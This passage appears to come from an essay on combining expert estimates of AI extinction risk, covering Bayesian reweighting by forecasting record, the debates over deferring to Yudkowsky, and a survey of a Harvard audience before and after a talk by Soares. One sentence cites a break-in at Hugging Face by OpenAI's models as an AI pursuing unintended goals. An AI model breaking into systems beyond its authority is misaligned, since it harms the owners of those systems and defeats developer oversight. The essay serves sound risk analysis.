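All these calculations assume that whoever was right about the olympiad is also more likely to be right about extinction. A reader who thinks this assumption has only an even chance of being true should move the weights about half as far, to roughly 64/36, which gives a pooled estimate of 2.1%.

Even that may be generous, because forecasting the olympiad tests only how well someone predicts the speed of AI progress. The two sides in the 2023 adversarial collaboration disagreed more about what goals AI systems would have and how well society would respond. The median sceptic already gave very capable AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100. Raising that to 100% would lift the sceptics' estimate for existential catastrophe only from 0.12% to about 0.13%, if the danger of such AI stayed the same.

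Speed could also matter because, if powerful AI arrives sooner, people have less time to prepare and more of the century remains in which something could go wrong. A sceptic who was wrong about the pace of progress should probably reconsider both how soon AI could displace humans and how likely extinction is.

Many of the tournament's short-run questions couldn't have shown which side forecasts better. Avital Morris, writing with the institute, notes that experts and superforecasters often gave the same short-run forecasts while disagreeing strongly about existential risk. If both sides give an outcome a 30% chance and it happens, Bayesian reweighting multiplies both weights by 0.3, so their relative weights stay the same.

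No one knows whether people who forecast well over one or two years also forecast well over 50 or 80 years. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* cites a literature review by Luke Muehlhauser, who found no good data on long-range forecasters. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) notes that for existential risk, feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-run substitutes for the long-run outcome are hard to find.

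### Garfinkel's case against extra deference to Yudkowsky

Many people who give the most pessimistic figure extra weight do so because Yudkowsky saw the danger early. In 2022, after Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was all but certain to die, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel replied in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that people should defer to Yudkowsky no more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time. Garfinkel also noted that Yudkowsky doesn't ask people to defer to him.

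Two of the predictions Garfinkel cites were clearly wrong. Until at least 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to arrive suddenly, by 2010 at the latest, and to cause human extinction by default. In 2001 he expected his small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. His institute sponsored a new programming language, Flare, for this purpose.

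The other examples are more debatable. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a small team using a few deep insights and little computing power to build an AI that would rewrite itself and soon transform the world. Hanson thought Yudkowsky underrated computing power and accumulated knowledge, both of which have since proved central. Garfinkel also thinks Yudkowsky treated his early arguments for AI risk as nearly conclusive when they still had large gaps. Those arguments relied, for instance, on a very sudden takeoff, which many researchers later doubted.

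Garfinkel called the examples "cherry-picked" in his heading and wrote that a fuller survey would make Yudkowsky look better. He later conceded that he should have explained how he chose them and should have argued more directly for his conclusion about deference.

Cherry-picking is a serious weakness in an argument about track records. A perfectly calibrated person who makes 50 predictions with 90% confidence will get about five wrong. A critic could list only those five, and an admirer only the other 45, but we need all 50 to judge whether 90% was the right level of confidence. Garfinkel's first example still deserves some weight, despite the selection and Yudkowsky's age at the time, because it closely resembles the claim now in dispute. It was a confident forecast that a technology that didn't yet exist would cause extinction within about a decade.

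### Ngo on originality

The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that anyone who works on new questions will have a mixed record. People who never make bold claims have no embarrassing predictions to find, so judging experts by their visible mistakes favours those who keep quiet. He considers Yudkowsky one of the best thinkers in the world on a very hard problem, and counts it in Yudkowsky's favour that much of the effective altruism community, which tries to work out how to do the most good, has moved towards Yudkowsky's views. Ngo thinks deference is mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and that exact probabilities matter much less.

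Garfinkel answered that someone can be an innovative thinker without their probabilities deserving extra weight. Another commenter added that the exact figures can matter a great deal for decisions. Preventing an extinction-level pandemic helps in only one possible future in 10,000 if AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone, but in half of them if AI is 50% likely to.

Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky is overconfident. As an illustration, he suggested assuming that Yudkowsky is twice as confident as he should be, then giving the corrected view about 30% of the weight. In the five-estimate example, Soares's 95% can stand in for Yudkowsky's view, and halving it gives 47.5%. If that gets 30% of the weight and the other four estimates share the rest equally, the pooled estimate is 21%. This is lower than the 26.7% from equal weights, even though the pessimist gets 30% of the weight instead of 20%. This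 is only a rough application of Ngo's numbers, which he meant for judging whether a research agenda was worth funding.

For a reader who only wants a probability, Garfinkel has the better argument. Having an important idea first is a good reason for others to examine it, but it doesn't show that its author knows how likely it is to be true. Early believers may have been early because they needed less evidence than others. But Ngo is right about silence, so an expert with no known mistakes hasn't necessarily earned a high weight.

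### The pessimists' record since 2022

Yudkowsky's record looks better on how fast AI would improve. In early 2022 he and Christiano published forecasts of whether an AI would reach gold level at the mathematics olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky said at least 16% and Christiano said 8%. An AI did reach it, so a reader who had weighted the two equally should have moved to about 67/33 in Yudkowsky's favour. Yudkowsky also gave that result a much higher chance than the tournament's superforecasters did, although the questions differed somewhat.

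Events so far have contradicted one part of the picture he gave in 2008. Large companies with enormous computing power built today's leading systems, and the public used each generation while the next was being developed. Small teams with a secret insight played little part. He could reply that the sudden jump is still to come, and he may be right, but nobody can score that prediction yet.

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models supports his general warning that AI systems may pursue goals their developers didn't intend. But many researchers with far lower extinction estimates expected such incidents too. An event that is nearly as likely under a 10% estimate of extinction as under a 95% estimate barely changes how much weight each expert should get. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is about superintelligence, so its main claim will stay untested until a superintelligence exists.

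Other pessimists have made conspicuous mistakes. In 2016 Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would be better than them at reading scans within five years, or perhaps ten. AI has become useful for reading scans, but hospitals still employ and train radiologists.

### The sceptics' record

Sceptics about extinction have tended to underestimate AI progress. The best evidence is the superforecasters' 9.7%, because the organisers chose the questions in advance and so could not cherry-pick them afterwards.

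The evidence about individual sceptics is as selective as Garfinkel's list. In January 2022, LeCun said that a language model trained only on text would never learn that an object resting on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, chatbots were answering that question correctly. In March 2022, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that deep learning, the method behind these models, was hitting a wall. The large gains of the next few years make that look wrong, although his complaint that the systems are unreliable has held up better. Hanson was closer to the truth than Yudkowsky about computing power, but he praised CYC, a project to give a computer common sense through hand-written rules. Garfinkel calls CYC a clear dead end and says Yudkowsky was more reasonable than Hanson on some other points in their debate.

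LeCun has also had a large success. He worked on neural networks for decades, including long periods when most of the field had little interest in them, and they now underlie nearly all modern AI. Ngo's defence of Yudkowsky therefore applies to LeCun too, because both men were early and right about something important and have made overconfident claims since. Huang has forecast demand for Nvidia's chips very successfully, but that has little to do with whether AI will kill people.

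Bayesian reweighting can't settle which of them has the better record, because they rarely attach numbers to their predictions. If LeCun's "never" meant 0%, his claim about the table should permanently reduce his weight to zero. If it meant 5%, his weight would fall tenfold relative to that of someone who had said 50%. The choice between these readings would affect his weight far more than the olympiad affected the superforecasters'.

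## How far the rules move someone who believes the highest figure

Someone who trusts only Soares starts at 95%. The people who came to hear him speak at Harvard in March 2026 had an average estimate of about 50%, and an hour of argument moved them only a small part of the way towards his.

### A Harvard audience before and after hearing Soares

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University*, surveyed the audience before and after the event. Soares summarised the case from his book in about 13 minutes. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using counterarguments he had collected from colleagues and people in AI safety, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys.

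The main question was how likely AI is to cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if AI companies carry on largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but this overstates the change because the median can only move a whole step at a time, as with the round numbers in the researchers' survey. The mean, calculated from the midpoints, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them, and 54 stayed in the same range.

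People who knew little about the subject moved the most.

| Familiarity with the arguments beforehand | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| a moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| a great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(One person had heard nothing at all about the arguments.)

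Before the event, estimates did not differ significantly with familiarity, so the differences afterwards probably came from the event. Among the 15 people who knew only a little, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. If each of the nine had been equally likely to move either way, all nine would have raised them about once in 500 times. The fall among the self-described experts comes from only two people and could easily be chance.

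Kestin and Soares describe the changes as belief updates, partly because people who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident in them. A persuasive talk could produce the same pattern whether or not its arguments were sound. Nobody surveyed a comparison audience that had spent an hour with LeCun, so the results can't separate the effect of good arguments from the effect of hearing mostly one side.

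According to the paper, the audience was self-selected and may have felt some pressure to give higher answers after the talk, even anonymously. Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the paper. The second survey came at the end of the event, so we don't know how long the change lasted.

### The five-estimate example under every rule

The table shows where each rule moves a person who starts at 95%, or odds of 19 to 1. The last column omits Soares's figure, which a reader might decide is too conditional to combine with the others.

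| Rule | Combined estimate | How far the odds fall | Combined estimate without the 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| highest estimate | 95% | not at all | 25% |
| linear pool | 26.7% | 52-fold | 9.6% |
| geometric pool | 13.4% | 123-fold | 4.4% |
| trimmed mean | 12.7% | 131-fold | 6.5% |
| median | 10% | 171-fold | 6.5% |
| lowest estimate | 0.4% | 4,700-fold | 0.4% |

Giving up the rule of trusting the highest estimate changes the result far more than the choice of what replaces it. Switching to the linear pool lowers the estimate by 68 percentage points, while the linear pool and the median are only 17 points apart, with odds that differ by a factor of about three. The four more reasonable ways of grouping the experts first gave 17% to 32%, and reweighting the tournament's two groups by their olympiad forecasts gave 27.0%. Even someone who can't decide between these methods can see that none of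 them gives a figure near 95%.

The comparison problems in the example probably make the combined figures too high as estimates of extinction alone. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the 25% and half of the 10% represents extinction and the rest disempowerment, and that the condition on Soares's 95% has a 60% chance of holding. The five estimates become 57%, 12.5%, 5%, 3% and 0.4%. Their linear pool is 15.6%, geometric pool 6.2%, trimmed mean 6.8% and median 5%. The definition of the disaster can therefore change the answer about as much as the choice between averaging probabilities and averaging odds.

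### The weight needed to keep a 90% belief

A person who still wants to believe something close to 95% could accept the linear pool but give Soares more weight. If his weight is w and the other four estimates, which average 9.6%, share the rest equally, the pooled estimate is

p = 95% × w + 9.6% × (1 − w).

The weight that produces a given belief is therefore w = (p − 9.6%)/85.4%.

| Weight on the 95% | Linear pool | Geometric pool |
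|---|---|---|
| one twentieth | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| one fifth | 26.7% | 13.4% |
| one half | 52.3% | 48.4% |
| four fifths | 77.9% | 85.1% |
| 94% | 89.9% | 93.0% |

The Harvard audience chose to spend an evening hearing Soares's case for near-certain extinction. Their average of 50.5% beforehand corresponds to a weight of 48% on Soares, and their average afterwards corresponds to 55%. They need not have reasoned in terms of weights, but the comparison gives a sense of scale.

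To keep a belief of 90%, a reader would need to give Soares's estimate a weight of 94%. If one of the five estimates is right, as the linear pool assumes, this means being 94% sure that it is Soares's. A reader who began with equal weights would need evidence about 64 times as likely if Soares is right as if one of the others is.

The record described earlier contains nothing that strong. Yudkowsky's advantage over Christiano on the mathematics olympiad question was a factor of two, so reaching 64 would take six independent successes of that size. He would also need the same advantage over all four other groups, on questions that bear on extinction and not just the speed of progress. A reader could also justify the weight by knowing that Soares had seen decisive evidence that the others hadn't, or that people capable of finding a flaw in his argument had looked hard and found none. The safety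 leaders are best placed to find such a flaw, and their median estimate is 25%.

Even complete trust in Soares may not bring the pooled estimate up to 90%, because his 95% depends on current trends continuing. If there is a one-in-ten chance that they won't, his view implies an overall risk of about 86%, ignoring any danger from weaker AI. To believe 90% on his authority, a reader has to be about 95% sure that current trends will continue and that nobody will do what he is campaigning for.

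Changing to the geometric pool doesn't help much, since a 90% belief still takes a weight of 88%.

### Someone who trusts only the lowest figure

The same rules move a person who believes only the superforecasters' 0.4%, or odds of 1 to 249.

| Rule | Combined estimate | How far the odds rise | Combined estimate without the 0.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear pool | 26.7% | 91-fold | 33.3% |
| geometric pool | 13.4% | 38-fold | 27.8% |
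| trimmed mean | 12.7% | 36-fold | 17.5% |
| median | 10% | 28-fold | 17.5% |

In percentage points, the optimist moves much less than the pessimist, by 10 to 26 points instead of 68 to 85. In odds, the linear pool moves the optimist further, so even if it seems unfair to Soares, it is harder on the superforecasters. The other three rules move the pessimist further in odds.

To stay at 1% under the linear pool, the optimist has to put 98% of the weight on the superforecasters. Justifying that weight takes evidence about 215 times as likely if the superforecasters are right as if one of the others is. Without Soares, the required weight is still 95%. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters were about as accurate overall as the domain experts, so their record there can't support a factor of 215. With a geometric pool, a weight of 80% is enough, but an optimist who prefers that pool should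 ask whether they would still prefer it if it raised the answer.

The optimist's one good defence is that the 0.4% covers only extinction, but this gives no reason to think the chance of losing control to AI is also 0.4%.

### Reporting a range

A reader who gives a single figure hides the choice that produced it. For the five-estimate example, it would be more honest to say something like "4% to 27%, depending mostly on how much weight I give to Soares, who is nearly certain". Leaving him out and averaging the odds gives the low end, while counting him as one of five and averaging the probabilities gives the high end.

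The weight on Soares matters more than the pooling method. Dropping him from the linear pool lowers the estimate by 17 points, while keeping him and switching to the geometric pool lowers it by 13. Someone who reports the range this way shows listeners what new information would change it, such as a reason to trust or distrust Soares. The range reflects only those two choices, so the true risk could lie outside it if all the experts share a mistake.

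These figures are still alarming. A 4.4% risk is about one chance in 23, and if the catastrophe killed everyone alive, that would mean some 350 million expected deaths. A person who moves from 95% to 10% still believes there is a one-in-ten chance of extinction or something comparably permanent. Across the whole range, precautions with small drawbacks remain worthwhile, but those justified only by a risk above 40% do not.

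A lower estimate may not make anyone less afraid. The Harvard surveys measured probability estimates, confidence and whether people thought AI risk should be a global priority (agreement rose from 93% to 96%). They didn't measure fear, so they don't show that people with lower estimates feel better. The reason to move from 95% to 10% is that 10% is better supported, and a reader might accept that and be just as frightened.

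### Yudkowsky and Lewis on epistemic modesty

Yudkowsky rejects the idea behind most of these rules. In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), he calls it modest epistemology, the view that people should distrust their own reasoning and defer to others. Gregory Lewis defends a strong version of this view in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017). He thinks people should nearly always follow an idealised expert consensus, which weights expert opinions to allow for bias, copying and differences in ability. In his view, they should give their own impression of the arguments no more weight than that of any other equally able person.

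Lewis gives the example of two equally good judges of trees who have shared all their reasons and still disagree. Adam gives an 80% chance that a tree is an oak, and Beatrice gives 40%. An outsider who knows only this should say 60%. Lewis thinks Adam should say 60% too, because the right answer can't depend on which of the two he is. If Adam argues that he finds the leaf shapes convincing, he counts the leaves twice, since they already went into his 80%.

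Yudkowsky objects that this ignores evidence. He compares it to judging whether you are awake using only the fact that you think you are. Dreaming people usually think so too, and people spend about a third of their lives asleep, so you would have to give a 33% chance that you are dreaming now, even though you have much better evidence to go on. Similarly, he says, someone who has studied probability and practised correcting their own mistakes shouldn't treat themselves as just another person who thinks they reason well.

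He also argues that experts can be wrong in predictable ways, because institutions often reward them for something other than being right. In the chapter *Living in an Inadequate World*, he says he came to think the Bank of Japan's policy was mistaken by siding with Scott Sumner and other dissenting economists, after reading their arguments and watching whose short-run predictions came true. He also describes curing his dandruff with an imported shampoo after a dermatologist had failed to. But he includes an example of being wrong, when he feared his girlfriend was having a stroke and she had a migraine. He concludes that he shouldn't trust either his doctor or himself without checking.

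Lewis accepts that experts fail but doubts that outsiders can tell when. In his view, good contrarians are right more often than chance but still less than half the time. Their dissent should therefore lower our confidence in the majority without making us adopt the dissenting view. In the five-estimate example, giving Soares's estimate a weight of less than one half keeps the linear pool below 52%.

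Yudkowsky makes a strong point that deference also requires judgment about whom to defer to. Most people believe in God. An atheist who favors deferring to others, but replies that the majority doesn't count on this question, has already used their own judgment about whose opinion matters. Lewis admits that everyone has to start with some judgment of their own, but compares expert opinion to a scientific instrument. We need our own senses to learn that a clock is reliable, but after that we should trust the clock over our sense of time.

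His own examples show how hard it can be to choose the right experts. In the early 1940s, specialists in explosives might have said that a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones was impossible, while physicists on the Manhattan Project knew otherwise. The choice is no easier for AI catastrophe. In a 2018 debate with Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, Lewis conceded that people can "gerrymander" the list of experts to get the answer they want. Habryka said that on whether cold fusion is possible, he would be torn between trusting a typical physicist and trusting a superforecaster who had spent a week on the question.

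Habryka also warned that errors spread when everyone forms opinions mainly from other people's opinions. In an example from Lewis's essay, Adam says 80%, while Beatrice and Charlie each privately think 40%, so the average should be 53%. If Beatrice first moves to 60% out of deference to Adam and reports that number, the average becomes 60%, because Adam's view has been counted one and a half times. Lewis therefore wants people to report their own impression separately from the belief they hold after listening to others. People who publish estimates of AI catastrophe rarely say which of the two they are reporting.

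Daoust takes a milder position in *Should Agents Be Immodest?*, arguing only that modesty is permissible in some social settings, such as juries, where people with limited abilities cooperate. Many philosophers think even this involves an incoherent kind of self-distrust.

### The objection for a reader who cannot judge the arguments

Most of Yudkowsky's case against modesty doesn't apply to someone who can't assess the arguments about AI. He complains that modest people discard what they know about the subject, but this reader has no such knowledge to discard. A reader who adopts 95% because Yudkowsky or Soares said so is already deferring, only to fewer people. Yudkowsky advises people to decide case by case whether to trust themselves over an institution, check the results when they can, and build up skill, but he doesn't tell them to take his number on trust.

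In *Living in an Inadequate World* he says that finding the right expert in an existing dispute takes far less work than becoming one, just as picking the winner of a 50-kilometre race from four runners is much easier than winning it. But he adds that picking correctly isn't easy, and that many people who try end up trusting faith healers. His own method with the Bank of Japan relied partly on understanding the economists' arguments. He also used the track-record test, watching whose predictions came true, but that test has so far provided little evidence about extinction.

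His argument about institutions can still justify changing the weights. A reader might reasonably suspect that AI researchers' financial interests make the field too relaxed about the risk. But discounting the mainstream isn't enough to reach 95%. Suppose a reader excludes the AI researchers, the tournament's domain experts and the superforecasters, leaving only Soares at 95% and the safety leaders at 25%. With equal weights, the linear pool is 60% and the geometric pool is 72%. Reaching 90% with the linear pool would take a weight of 93% on Soares, and the reader would have to explain why the safety leaders are wrong too.

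Lewis says we should believe experts when they agree and have little confidence in any answer when they don't. That rules out both 95% and 0.4% for this reader, but it too leaves open the choice between 5% and 25%.

### A reader who can judge some of the arguments

The balance changes once a reader can assess even part of the dispute. At Harvard, Kestin asked whether language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI, because they learn from human writing and so may understand human goals better. Someone who has studied how these models work could form a view on whether Soares has a good answer.

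How far a reader's judgment of who won this argument should move them depends on how reliable that judgment is. Suppose they start with equal weights, and whichever side is right about the overall risk also has the better argument on this point. A reader who identifies the better argument 75% of the time should multiply the odds that Soares is right by 0.75/0.25, or 3, if they think he won, and divide by 3 if they think he lost.

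| How often the reader judges such arguments correctly | Linear pool if they judge that Soares won | Linear pool if they judge that he lost |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no better than guessing) | 26.7% | 26.7% |
| 55% | 29.6% | 24.1% |
| 75% | 46.2% | 16.2% |
| 90% | 68.7% | 11.9% |

A reader who is barely more accurate than a coin flip should hardly change their estimate, while one who is right nine times in ten should end up at either 69% or 12%. One exchange settles less than the model implies, since Soares could lose an argument about language models and still be right about the danger. But the model shows why Yudkowsky and Lewis can give opposite advice without either being foolish, since they disagree mainly about how reliable people's own judgments are.

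Lewis's recommendation to follow experts whatever one makes of their reasons also seems too strict. If an expert argued that AI can't cause extinction because it never has, a reader could see the mistake without technical training and give that expert less weight.

People don't know which row of the table they belong in. At Harvard, the listeners who had known only a little gained the most confidence, an average of 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole group. They were probably better informed after an hour, but they can't have learned in that time how often they judge such arguments correctly.

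Lewis suggests that anyone who thinks they have found a decisive argument should show it to the experts and see whether the experts change their minds. Something close to this has already happened with the main argument in Soares's book. The book had been in print for months when the safety leaders answered their survey in February 2026. Most of them have presumably heard the argument, there or elsewhere, and their median estimate was still 25%.
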